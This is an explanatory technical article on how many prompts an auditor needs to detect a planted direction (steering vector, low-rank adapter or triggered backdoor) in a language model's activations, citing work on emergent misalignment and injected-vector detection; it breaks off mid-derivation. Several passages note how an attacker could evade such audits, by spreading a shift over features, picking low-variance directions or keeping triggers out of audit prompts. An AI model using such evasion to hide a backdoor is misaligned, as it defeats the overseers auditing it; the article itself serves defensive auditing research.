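# How many prompts does it take to detect a planted direction in a model's activations?

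## What is a planted direction, and what does the auditor get to see?

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and computes its answer from them. Altering the model, by training it further or by editing it, changes those numbers and therefore the model's behaviour. The altered model may favour one country's interests, or ignore its safety training when a secret phrase appears. A planted direction is a fixed direction in the space of the numbers along which the altered model's values are shifted, or more spread out, compared with a clean model's. It is about the simplest trace an alteration can leave. An auditor who suspects an alteration can run prompts through the model, record the numbers and look for this difference.

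A planted direction is hard to detect because the model's activations are thousands of numbers that vary from prompt to prompt for unrelated reasons, and the auditor usually does not know which direction to look in. High-dimensional statistics, which deals with data that have about as many variables as observations or more, has theorems on how strong a signal must be before any test can find it in such noise. These theorems are about random vectors in general, so applying them to a language model requires an assumption about how its activations vary, and the conclusions may not hold if that assumption is wrong.

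### Activations, prompts and small changes to a model

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of d numbers for each one. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) note in *Watch the Weights* that most methods for inspecting a model's internals use activations from the residual stream. The width d is in the thousands. Gupta (2026), in *The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment*, uses 4,096 for a standard model with seven billion parameters.

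The sample size n is the number of independent prompts, so each prompt has to yield one vector. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, take the activation at the last token of the prompt; averaging over the tokens of the answer is a common alternative. A prompt of 500 tokens produces 500 activations at each layer, but they share a subject and a context, so they carry far less information than 500 separate prompts. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, likewise counts prompts rather than answers, because treating several answers to one prompt as independent would inflate the sample size.

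The smallest alteration anyone can make is to add one fixed vector to the residual stream at one layer, every time the model runs. That is a steering vector. Next in simplicity comes a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small dataset. The trainer freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns only a small correction to it, which *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) writes as

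W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows and α is a scaling constant. For an input x, the adapter changes the matrix's output by (α/r)BAx. When r = 1, Ax is a single number and B is a single column, so every input moves the output along the same line, by an amount that depends on the input.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, fitted a rank-one adapter to each attention and feed-forward matrix of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. On three reasoning benchmarks, the adapters recovered 73–90% of the gains from full fine-tuning. However, there were 448 of them, each with its own direction. A rank-one change to a single matrix shifts that matrix's output along one line, but later layers process the shift nonlinearly, and *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* warns that the resulting change in the activations may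 have a much higher effective rank than the adapter.

The opposite happens too. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters on a single layer of Google's Gemma 3 12B. They then compared the vectors each adapter added at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Nearly all the cosines were close to 1 in absolute value, so each adapter was in effect using only one of the 64 directions available to it.

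### Evidence that a few directions can carry a behaviour

The best-studied case is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Turner and colleagues showed that year that a single rank-one adapter is enough to produce the effect. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it with a rank-one adapter trained on risky financial advice.

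Also in 2025, Soligo and colleagues asked whether models misaligned by different datasets share a direction. They used mean differences. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) describes a version that averages the activations over misaligned answers, subtracts the average over aligned answers to the same prompts, and scales the result to length one. According to Nadaf's account of the 2025 results, the directions from different datasets had cosines above 0.8 in all but four layers. In the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.014. Removing one of the dataset directions from the activations at every layer cut the rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models trained differently reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

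In that work, the cosine between the shared direction and the vector that the rank-one adapter adds was only 0.04. The vector added at one layer is thus almost at right angles to the direction that appears in the activations after the model has processed it. For an auditor, a planted direction therefore has to mean the direction at the layer where they record activations, even if the attacker inserted a different vector at an earlier layer.

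How far this generalises depends partly on the training data. In one 32-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. The training method also matters. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that a rank-32 adapter trained on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B misaligned in 3.4% of answers, against 0.3% for full fine-tuning on identical data. Nadaf needed four directions for each subject area rather than one. Removing their shared part from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Rao and colleagues question how durable misalignment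 and its repair are once the training answers are matched for length.

Low-rank implants exist, and an attacker who wants one can make one, which is reason enough to ask when they are detectable. Their existence is only weak evidence about the rank of implants that nobody has found yet.

### A model of the data

Write x for the activation that one prompt produces, and suppose that

x = μ + b + s·a·v.

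Here μ is the mean activation of the clean model, and b is the activation's ordinary variation from prompt to prompt, which follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The planted direction v has length one, a is the size of the implant, and s is how strongly this prompt excites v. In a clean model a = 0. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) has the closest published setup, in which a vector αv is added to the residual stream and the variation between prompts is treated as Gaussian. This is an assumption about language models, since real activations depart from a Gaussian in several ways.

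Everything about detection turns on how s behaves.

| Case | Values of s | Mean activation | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | always 1 | μ + av | Σ |
| Varying | mean 0, variance 1 | μ | Σ + a²vv′ |
| Trigger | 1 with probability p, otherwise 0 | μ + pav | Σ + p(1 − p)a²vv′ |

The matrix vv′ adds variance only along v. A steering vector is the constant case, so it moves the whole cloud of activations without changing its shape. In the varying case, some prompts push the activation one way along v and some push it the other way, so the cloud stretches along v but its center stays in place. A rank-one adapter often moves and stretches the cloud at once. If s has mean m and variance τ², the mean moves by mav and the covariance grows by τ²a²vv′.

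The table assumes that s is independent of the background b. This is a simplification for an adapter, because s = Ax is computed from an activation. When s depends on b, the covariance can also change along the adapter's input direction, so a rank-one implant may change the covariance along two directions.

A trigger is an input feature that switches on a hidden behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan give the standard example of a string that makes the model abandon its safety constraints. Averaging over prompts greatly dilutes the trigger's effect. With a = 10 and one prompt in a thousand containing the trigger, the mean along v moves by 0.01 and the variance grows by about 0.1. If none of the auditor's prompts contains the trigger, the recorded activations have exactly the same distribution as a clean model's.

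A planted direction can be present on every prompt even if the behaviour it causes is conditional on a trigger. Wang and colleagues trained a vector that they added at the last token of every prompt, and the model still took risks only when the trigger was present, with accuracy near 100% on new examples of the kind used in training. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, which makes a difference only if the trigger is present. The behaviour is rare, but s is constant, so ordinary prompts would expose the shift.

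### Whitening

How easily the auditor can detect a shift depends on its direction as well as its size a, because clean activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the activations have two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second. A shift of length 3 along the first axis is only 0.3 standard deviations, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Along the second axis, the same shift is 3 standard deviations, and a single prompt is often enough to detect it.

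Whitening puts all directions on one scale. The auditor replaces each activation x by z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ), which in this example divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone. Clean activations then have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. A constant shift has whitened size

δ = a√(v′Σ⁻¹v),

which is the signal strength, and the same quantity that Fonseca Rivera and Africa derive as the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible detector. A shift of length 3 halfway between the two axes has δ ≈ 2.1. Whitening also turns it: the rescaled shift points almost straight along the quiet axis, since that is where nearly all the evidence lies.

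Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation is not enough when coordinates are correlated. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A shift of length 1 has δ ≈ 0.73 if it raises both equally, but δ ≈ 3.2 if it raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount.

For an implant that varies, the matching quantity is the spike θ, which is the extra variance along v divided by the whitened background variance. In the first example, with a = 3 and s of variance 1, θ is 0.09 along the loud axis and 9 along the quiet one. From here on, v denotes the whitened direction, again with length one.

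Whitening requires Σ, which for d = 4,096 has about 8.4 million distinct entries. An auditor with fewer than 4,096 clean prompts cannot invert a direct estimate of Σ.

### The test and its two errors

The auditor has to choose between two hypotheses. Under the null hypothesis, the model is clean and the whitened activations follow N(0, I), a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. Under the alternative, the model has an implant and the activations follow N(δv, I) if s is constant or N(0, I + θvv′) if s is Gaussian. *Approximation Bounds for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2012) states the Gaussian-s problem in this form, for a v with few non-zero entries. A test is any rule that takes the n activations and either flags the model or passes it.

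A detector's false-positive rate is the probability that it flags a clean model, and its power is the probability that it flags a model with an implant. Neither number means much alone. For example, among the detectors that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained, the one built on DeepSeek 7B raised no false alarms but missed half of the injected vectors.

Suppose the auditor knows v and its sign, has one prompt, and flags the model when the whitened activation along v exceeds 1.645. This test flags a clean model 5% of the time and a model with a δ = 1 implant only 26% of the time. Detecting the implant 95% of the time would require δ = 3.29.

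Usually the auditor does not know v, so the test must work for any direction the attacker might choose. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (2018) points out that an arbitrary unknown direction is equivalent to one drawn uniformly at random, because whitened noise has the same distribution in every direction. Choosing v carefully therefore gives the attacker no advantage over choosing it at random, provided that the auditor has no prior idea of v and that δ or θ stays the same.

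The running example is a model with d = 4,096 and a test with a 5% false-positive rate and 95% power. A clean whitened activation has a length of about 64, plus or minus 0.7. A shift of δ = 1 along v is one standard deviation in that direction, but it raises the typical length only to 64.008, so an auditor who looks only at the activation's overall size would miss it. With 100 prompts, the aspect ratio γ = d/n is about 41. Its square root, √γ, is the BBP threshold, the spike strength at which extra variance starts to show in the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance.

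### Detecting, estimating, identifying

Detecting an implant means establishing that one exists, estimating it means finding a vector close to v, and identifying it means saying what it makes the model do. Gupta's proposed test for weight changes treats these as separate steps. An eigenvalue indicates that something is there, its eigenvector estimates the direction, and steering the model along that estimate checks whether it controls the behaviour.

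Estimating v is normally at least as hard as detecting it, because an auditor with a good estimate can project activations from fresh prompts onto it and run the easy one-dimensional test. *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace* (2021) proves a version of this for a related problem. Estimation and detection can have different thresholds, though *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA for Spiked Random Matrices and Synchronization* (2016) attributes this to unnatural counterexamples in the matrix problems it studies.

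Identifying what a planted direction represents is a separate problem from detecting it, and the theorems do not cover it. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's experiments, the best model trained to report vectors injected into its own activations detected 95.5% of them and named the right concept for 71.2%. Human-designed audits mostly aim at identification from the start. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implanted 14 hidden behaviours in 56 models with rank-64 adapters and had an AI agent guess each behaviour. Several of the agent's tools took activations from just 50 generic prompts. Tools that use the model's internals raised the agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents about the behaviour and given the milder of two kinds of training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations. A failure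 there could mean that the 50 prompts held no detectable signal or that the agent could not interpret the signal, and a success rate alone does not show which.

### What the auditor holds

The null hypothesis assumes that μ and Σ are known, so an auditor who has only activations is in a worse position than the formulas suggest. Without a clean reference, the auditor cannot detect a constant shift with any number of prompts, because a clean model might also have had the mean μ + av. Extra variance along v doesn't show that a direction was planted either, because every model has directions in which it varies a lot. The auditor therefore needs a reference from the developer's records, related models or an assumption about what clean activations look like.

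The best reference is the clean base model. An auditor who has it can run the same text through both models and subtract one set of activations from the other, which cancels the variation they share. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this with 10,000 samples of ordinary text, averaging the difference at each of the first five tokens. It finds a constant shift that reveals the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text is unrelated to that subject. Mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning removed most of the shift, so an attacker has some control over it.

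Some auditors will have candidate directions, such as the misalignment direction from an earlier case. A test along a candidate c detects only the part of the implant that lies along c, which is δ times the whitened cosine between c and v. If the cosines that Li and colleagues measured survived whitening, the medical direction would detect about three quarters of a financial implant's strength and practically none of an insecure-code implant's. Fonseca Rivera and Africa saw the same dependence in their trained detectors. A detector trained on mean-difference vectors detected 91% of vectors whose cosine with that type was 0.86, and 1% of those at 0.29.

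An auditor who has both the clean and the altered weights can subtract one set from the other. If the attacker used a rank-one adapter, the difference is exactly a rank-one matrix, which reveals the planted direction without any prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan build a monitor from the leading singular vectors of such differences, which are the directions in which the weights changed most. It caught between 56% and 100% of triggered completions, depending on the model, at a false-positive rate below 1.04%. That rate is the share of ordinary prompts wrongly flagged within one model, whereas the 5% in the running example is the share of clean models wrongly flagged. If the attacker fine-tunes all the weights, the difference is no longer exactly low-rank, and it includes every harmless change along with the harmful one. Gupta proposes a way to tell them apart that assumes harmful updates concentrate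 in a few directions while benign updates of equal size spread over many, but presents this assumption as a hypothesis still to be tested.

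## How many prompts reveal a constant shift, with and without knowing its direction?

An auditor without the altered weights has to find the implant in the activations. The number of prompts this takes depends on the implant's strength and on what the auditor knows about its direction. The simplest implant shifts every activation by the same whitened amount δ. At δ = 0.5 in the running example, the auditor needs 44 prompts if they know the direction and about 1,230 if they know nothing about it. Both figures assume that whitened activations are exactly Gaussian and that the auditor knows their clean mean and covariance.

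### A known direction

If the auditor knows v, each prompt reduces to one number, the score v′z. In the original coordinates, this score is proportional to u′Σ⁻¹(x − μ), where u is the planted direction before whitening. Engineers call it a matched filter.

For n prompts, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the altered and the clean model is

δ(v′z₁ + … + v′zₙ) − nδ²/2.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test at any false-positive rate flags the model when this ratio exceeds a cutoff. Fonseca Rivera and Africa apply the lemma in the same way to a single activation. The ratio depends on the data only through the sum of the scores, so nothing else in the activations can improve the test.

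The average score times √n has a standard normal distribution if the model is clean. With the implant, its mean rises to √n·δ and its variance stays at 1. A 5% false-positive rate puts the cutoff at 1.645, and 95% power requires √n·δ to exceed the cutoff by another 1.645. Therefore

n = (1.645 + 1.645)²/δ² ≈ 10.8/δ²,

which for δ = 0.5 is 43.3, or 44 prompts. Halving the shift quadruples the number. An auditor who knows the line but not which way along it the shift points has to watch both tails, which raises the requirement to 52.

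### An unknown direction

Without v, the auditor can still average the whitened activations and ask whether the average is too long. Call the average z̄. In a clean model it should be close to zero, but each of its d coordinates has some noise left, so n‖z̄‖² has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). A shift adds nδ² to the mean. The auditor therefore computes

n‖z̄‖² − d

and flags the model if the result is above 1.645·√(2d), which is about 149 for d = 4,096. The noise contributes 4,096 on average, but the auditor can subtract that. Only the fluctuation around it, about 90.5, hides the signal, and this is why the cost grows with √d rather than d.

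Setting nδ² equal to 3.29·√(2d) gives 1,191 prompts at δ = 0.5. This is slightly too low because the shift also raises the statistic's variance to 2d + 4nδ². Including that gives 1,234 prompts, 28 times as many as for a known direction. Activations four times as wide would require about twice as many prompts.

The auditor has to average the activations before measuring length. Averaging the squared lengths of individual activations instead would take about 1.4 million prompts at δ = 0.5, because those lengths contain almost none of the evidence, which is in the tendency of activations from different prompts to shift in the same direction.

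### Why no test needs fewer

Suppose the attacker draws v at random. The best test then compares the likelihood of the data under the clean model with its average over all possible directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so data that favour one direction say almost nothing about another, and most of the evidence disappears in the average. Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues (2010), in *On combinatorial testing problems*, turn this into a bound for signals that occupy an unknown subset of coordinates. The same calculation for directions shows that, for every test,

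false-positive rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − ½√(exp(n²δ⁴/2d) − 1).

With 100 prompts and δ = 0.5, the right-hand side of the bound is 0.86. A test with a 5% false-positive rate then has at most 19% power, and the norm test has about 9%. With the same 100 prompts, an auditor who knew v would detect the implant more than 99.9% of the time. The bound stays close to 1 until nδ² is comparable to √d, so an auditor who doesn't know v needs at least on the order of √d/δ² prompts.

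This is an old result in the theory of minimax testing, which studies the best performance that a test can guarantee in the worst case. Baraud (2000), in *Non Asymptotic Minimax Rates of Testing in Signal Detection*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2002, credits Ingster's papers of 1993 as the landmark. Ingster's results describe the limit of vanishing noise. Baraud proves a bound with explicit constants that holds for any noise level: a test with false-positive rate α misses some direction with probability at least β whenever

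nδ² ≤ √(2Ld), where L = ln(1 + 4(1 − α − β)²).

When d = 4,096 and δ = 0.5, a test therefore needs at least about 435 prompts to guarantee 95% power with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) contains a shorter proof of the √d/δ² rate, without the constants.

The gap between 435 and 1,234 comes from the proof technique. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) notes that the test based on squared length maximises the minimum power over all shifts of at least a given size. Whitened noise is symmetric, so a test that has to work for every v gains nothing by favouring some directions, and a test that treats all directions alike can use only the length of z̄. For exactly Gaussian activations, 1,234 is therefore the true minimum for an auditor who wants 95% power against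 every direction. A test can do better against some directions if it gives up power against others.

### A list of candidates

Auditors often have a list of M candidate directions. The list might come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to write activations as sums of a few recurring directions, called features. The auditor can apply a matched filter for each candidate and flag the model if any score is high enough.

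More candidates mean more chances of a false alarm. To keep the overall rate at 5%, the auditor can allow each candidate a rate of 0.05/M. For M = 10,000 the cutoff rises from 1.645 to 4.42, and

n = (4.42 + 1.645)²/δ² ≈ 36.7/δ²,

or 147 prompts at δ = 0.5. A million candidates would need only 195. The cutoff grows so slowly because the tails of a Gaussian are thin. Addario-Berry and colleagues use the standard result that the largest of N standard normal scores averages at most √(2 ln N), which is 4.3 for 10,000. In the limit of large M, the number of prompts therefore grows as 2 ln M/δ².

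This added requirement is close to the smallest possible when the candidates are nearly at right angles to one another. Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that, when most pairs of dictionary entries have low correlation, some test can detect signals above a sharp threshold, while no test does much better than a coin toss below it. Their result also covers dictionaries with far more entries than dimensions, as sparse autoencoders usually have.

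If the candidates overlap, the auditor may need fewer prompts. Suppose all 10,000 have whitened cosines of 0.8 with one another. Each then has a cosine of about 0.89 with their average, and a single matched filter along the average needs only 55 prompts. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) uses the same kind of average test alongside a scan over all candidates, and derives its lower bounds from the distribution of the overlap between candidates.

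The calculation assumes that v is on the list. If it isn't, and the nearest candidate has a whitened cosine c with v, the number of prompts rises by a factor of 1/c². A list of 10,000 candidates then needs fewer prompts than the norm test only if c is above about 0.35. Random candidates would not help, because the best of 10,000 has a cosine of about 0.06 with v, and the auditor would need about 40,000 prompts.

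An attacker who knows the dictionary can exploit this by spreading the shift over several features. Spreading it equally over nine features at right angles to each other is enough to lower the best cosine to a third. The norm test then becomes the better choice, because it depends only on δ and is unaffected by the spreading. For shifts spread over an intermediate number of features, Arias-Castro and colleagues recommend the higher criticism, which checks whether too many scores are moderately high even if none is extreme. For a dictionary of 10,000, their theory suggests using the highest score when up to about 10 features move, the higher criticism between about 10 and 100, and a test of overall size above that. These boundaries are asymptotic, so they are only rough guides at this size.

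### Detecting the shift before locating it

The average z̄ is also the natural estimate of the shift, but it is a poor one at the sample size where detection becomes reliable. With 1,234 prompts, the shift has a length of 0.5 and the noise in z̄ has a length of about 1.8, so the cosine between z̄ and v is about 0.26. That is far above the 0.016 typical of two random directions, but noise still makes up 93% of the squared length of z̄.

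In general the squared cosine is about nδ²/(nδ² + d), so a good estimate needs on the order of d/δ² prompts. Signal and noise are equal in length at 16,384 prompts, and reaching a cosine of 0.9 takes about 70,000. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) gives rates of √d/δ² for testing a mean and d/δ² for learning it to within δ, and describes the gap as a prime example of testing needing fewer samples than learning.

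| Prompts needed (d = 4,096) | δ = 2 | δ = 1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect, direction known | 3 | 11 | 44 | 1,083 |
| Detect, 10,000 candidates | 10 | 37 | 147 | 3,675 |
| Detect, direction unknown | 78 | 309 | 1,234 | about 30,900 |
| Estimate with cosine 0.9 | about 4,400 | about 17,500 | about 70,000 | about 1.7 million |

An auditor can thus have good evidence that something has shifted the activations but be unable to find out what the shift does, because steering the model along z̄ would mostly add noise. But this rough estimate is good enough for a second test. Projecting the activations from fresh prompts onto z̄ leaves a shift of about 0.13, which a matched filter can detect with about 620 of these prompts.

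### When the auditor has to estimate the reference

The norm test is sensitive to errors in the auditor's estimate of normal activations. If the real clean variance is 4% higher than the auditor thinks, n‖z̄‖² rises by 164 on average. This exceeds the margin of 149, so the test will flag most clean models.

Chen and Qin (2010), in *A Two-Sample Test for High-Dimensional Data with Applications to Gene-Set Testing*, avoid this problem. The squared length of an average contains the products of each activation with itself and the products of different activations. They drop the first kind, which carry no information about the mean, and average zᵢ′zⱼ only over pairs of different prompts. The resulting statistic has mean δ² if there is a shift and zero otherwise, whatever the covariance is. They also estimate its standard deviation from the data. In the running example, the test takes the same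 1,234 prompts as before.

*Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2022) gives a simpler test. The auditor splits the prompts into two halves, averages each half and takes the inner product of the two averages. This needs about 1,730 prompts at δ = 0.5, 40% more than the previous test. Its advantage is a proof that the √d/δ² rate holds even if the altered model has a completely different covariance, which is useful against low-rank adapters because they often change the covariance too. The proof guarantees success with probability 2/3, and its constants are larger than the Gaussian calculation suggests.

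Removing the self-products does not correct an error in the mean. If the auditor estimates μ from a separate set of clean prompts, that estimate has its own noise, and the audit takes about 2,470 prompts from each model. Running the same prompts through both models can reduce this number.

The covariance is harder to estimate. The classical test for a shifted mean, Hotelling's T², whitens the data with the inverse of a covariance matrix estimated from the sample, so it cannot be computed when there are fewer observations than dimensions. Bai and Saranadasa (1996), in *Effect of High Dimension*, showed that it performs badly even when there are slightly more. Estimating the covariance multiplies the effective signal by √(1 − y), where y is the number of dimensions divided by the number of observations. For 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 observations, that factor is 0.43. The signal shrinks because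 the estimated matrix is badly distorted at such sizes, and inverting it magnifies the error. At y = 0.93, its largest eigenvalue is about 3,000 times its smallest, even if the true eigenvalues are all equal.

Bai and Saranadasa and Chen and Qin respond by not whitening at all. For a raw shift of length a, the number of prompts in the one-sample version of the test is then roughly

n = 3.29·√(2 tr Σ²)/a²,

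where tr Σ² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of Σ. Eigenvalues well above the rest dominate this sum, so the choice matters a great deal for activations. Suppose that 96 of the 4,096 directions have variance 100 and the others have variance 1. A shift with δ = 0.5 along one of the quiet directions has a raw length of only 0.5, and the unwhitened test needs about 18,000 prompts to detect it. Along one of the loud directions, δ = 0.5 means a raw length of 5, and about 225 prompts are enough. Skipping the whitening therefore amounts to a bet that the attacker used a loud direction. An attacker who knows which test the auditor runs can choose a quiet one.

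Repeated prompts can also cause false alarms. Eight copies of one prompt among 1,234 would add about 186 to the norm statistic, enough to flag a clean model more often than not. Canonne and colleagues note that a single corrupted observation can make the norm test fail, even if the auditor first discards observations of unusual length. In the running example, an activation of ordinary length that lined up with the sum of the others would raise or lower the statistic by about 230. An attacker would need access to the other activations to arrange this, and an implant that processes one prompt at a time has no such access. Canonne and colleagues also give a quadratic-time test that withstands such tampering. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it needs more than √d/δ² observations only when the corrupted share exceeds δ/d^(1/4), or about 6% here.

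### An experiment with injected vectors

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether language models can learn to detect shifts in their own activations. They made a vector for a concept such as "London" by taking the model's activation on the prompt "Tell me about London" and subtracting its average activation for 152 household objects and other neutral words. They added α times this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt, about two thirds of the way through the layers. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report whether anyone had injected a thought and what it was, using low-rank adapters and 500 training concepts.

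On 121 concepts that were not in the training set, the fine-tuned models detected between 43.3% and 95.5% of the injections. Before fine-tuning, none detected more than 8.1%. The main test produced no false positives in only 125 clean trials, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2.4%. When the injection position varied in Google's Gemma 2 9B, the false-positive rate was between 4% and 6%.

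Their prediction came from the matched-filter formula, in which the signal-to-noise ratio is the whitened size of the shift and so grows in proportion to α. Detection should therefore rise steeply once α passes some critical value. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was 0% at α = 0.5, 56% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2. These results roughly fit the formula, but the rise is too steep for a matched filter with a fixed cutoff. A Gaussian curve through the points at α = 1 and α = 2 would predict about 29% detection at α = 0.5 and a false-positive rate of about 10%. The values of α also can't be read as values of δ, because α multiplies the concept vector's own length.

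The way detection depends on direction is also consistent with a matched filter. Across ten other methods of computing the vectors, all scaled to the same length, the detection rate had a correlation above 0.9 with the vectors' cosine similarity to the type used in training. Vectors from ridge regression, with a cosine of 0.70, were detected 64% of the time, while random directions were never detected.

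That failure is partly a result of the training. One example in eight contained a random vector, which the model learned to report as no injection, as the researchers intended. Detecting a random direction from a single prompt would have been hard anyway. For d = 4,096, the best possible test needs δ = 3.3 if the direction is known and 17.6 if it is not. The detector in these experiments is a fine-tuned model, which may perform well below the best test on the same activations. The results illustrate how detection depends on strength and direction, but they don't establish a limit for other detectors.

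## When does a planted direction show in the covariance, and can anything be detected below that point?

An implant that pushes some prompts' activations one way along v and others the opposite way doesn't change the average activation, so the norm test can't detect it. It can be detected only through the extra variance θ it adds along v. An auditor who knows v can do this easily using the scores v′z, which have variance 1 in a clean model and 1 + θ in an altered one. At θ = 1, it takes 46 prompts to tell the two apart with a 5% false-positive rate and 95% power.

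If the auditor doesn't know v, an implant that moves each prompt's activation by δ or −δ at random along v is much harder to detect than a constant shift of size δ. A constant shift adds δ² to the inner product of every pair of activations from different prompts, so its contributions add up over all pairs. The random implant adds δ² for half of the pairs and subtracts δ² for the other half, so the auditor can only look for inner products whose squares are slightly too large on average. For this implant θ = δ², and the number of prompts needed grows as d/δ⁴ rather than √d/δ². At δ = 0.5 in the running example, that number rises from 1,234 to more than 65,000.

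### Large eigenvalues in clean activations

The auditor's main tool is the sample covariance matrix

S = (z₁z₁′ + … + zₙzₙ′)/n.

The largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance S is the largest sample variance in any direction, and its eigenvector gives that direction. Computing the leading eigenvectors is called principal component analysis (PCA). In a clean model the true variance is 1 in every direction, but the eigenvalues of S are close to 1 only if there are far more prompts than dimensions.

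With 100 prompts, for example, each activation has a squared length of about 4,096 and is nearly at right angles to the others. Each activation alone contributes 4,096/100, or about 41, to the sample variance along its own direction. The covariance matrix therefore has 100 eigenvalues near 41 and 3,996 that are exactly zero, even though the model is clean.

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes this spread. As d and n grow with d/n approaching γ, the histogram of the non-zero eigenvalues approaches a fixed curve,

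f(x) = √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πγx), with a = (1 − √γ)² and b = (1 + √γ)².

If γ is above 1, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are zero. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, add that the largest eigenvalue of a sample with no planted direction converges to the upper edge b. The non-zero eigenvalues therefore run from about 29 to 55 with 100 prompts and from 0 to 4 with 4,096. With 16,384 prompts, they still run from 0.25 to 2.25.

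The upper edge, (1 + √γ)², comes from the largest singular value of the activation matrix. If the activations are the rows of an n × d matrix of independent standard normal numbers, that singular value is about √n + √d, and dividing it by √n and squaring gives the edge. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, uses a bound that holds for any finite n ≤ d: the probability that the singular value exceeds √n + √d + t√d is below exp(−dt²/2). With 4,096 prompts, a clean model therefore has less than a 1% chance of an eigenvalue above 4.2.

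### The threshold

The spiked covariance model, which the statistician Iain Johnstone proposed in 2001, adds the implant to this noise. All the true eigenvalues are 1 except the one along v, which is 1 + θ. If θ is small, the largest sample eigenvalue stays at the Marchenko–Pastur edge, as it would in a clean model. Once θ exceeds √γ, one eigenvalue separates from the rest and converges to

λ = (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ).

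Its eigenvector then points partly along v, with a squared cosine of

(1 − γ/θ²)/(1 + γ/θ).

Below √γ the squared cosine converges to zero, so the leading eigenvector is no closer to v than a random direction is.

The point θ = √γ is called the BBP threshold, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005), they proved the transition for complex Gaussian data and conjectured that real data have the same critical value. Baik and Silverstein proved the transition for real data and for every γ, without assuming Gaussian noise. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* credits the cosine formula to Johnstone and Lu.

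With d = 4,096, the threshold is 6.4 at 100 prompts, 2 at 1,024, 1 at 4,096 and 0.5 at 16,384. A spike half as large needs four times as many prompts to show. With 100 prompts, an auditor can find only implants that make the standard deviation along v at least 2.7 times as large as in a clean model.

At γ = 1 and θ = 2, the formulas give an outlying eigenvalue of 4.5, above the edge of 4, and a squared cosine of one half. The true variance along v is 3, so the eigenvalue is biased upward. *PCA in High Dimensions* lists this bias, along with unreliable eigenvectors, among the most notable effects of having about as many dimensions as observations. The auditor can correct the bias by solving the eigenvalue formula for θ. At γ = 1, an eigenvalue of 4.5 means θ + 1/θ = 2.5, and the solution above the threshold is θ = 2.

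Baik and Silverstein simulated data with 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 observations, where spikes of 2 and 3 should produce eigenvalues of 3.75 and 4.67. The observed values were 3.78 and 4.59 with Gaussian data, and 3.76 and 4.67 with data built from variables equal to +1 or −1.

### Why the threshold is at √γ

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché wrote that the critical value came from "a detail of computations" and that they did not yet have an intuitive reason for it. Nadler derived the value using only linear algebra.

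Choose coordinates so that v is the first axis. The top left entry of S is then the sample variance along v, about 1 + θ. The block for the other d − 1 coordinates is pure noise, with eigenvalues λⱼ that follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. The rest of the first row and column holds the chance correlations between the first coordinate and the others. Rotating the noise block to make it diagonal leaves non-zero entries only on the diagonal and in the first row and column. The eigenvalues λ of such a matrix solve

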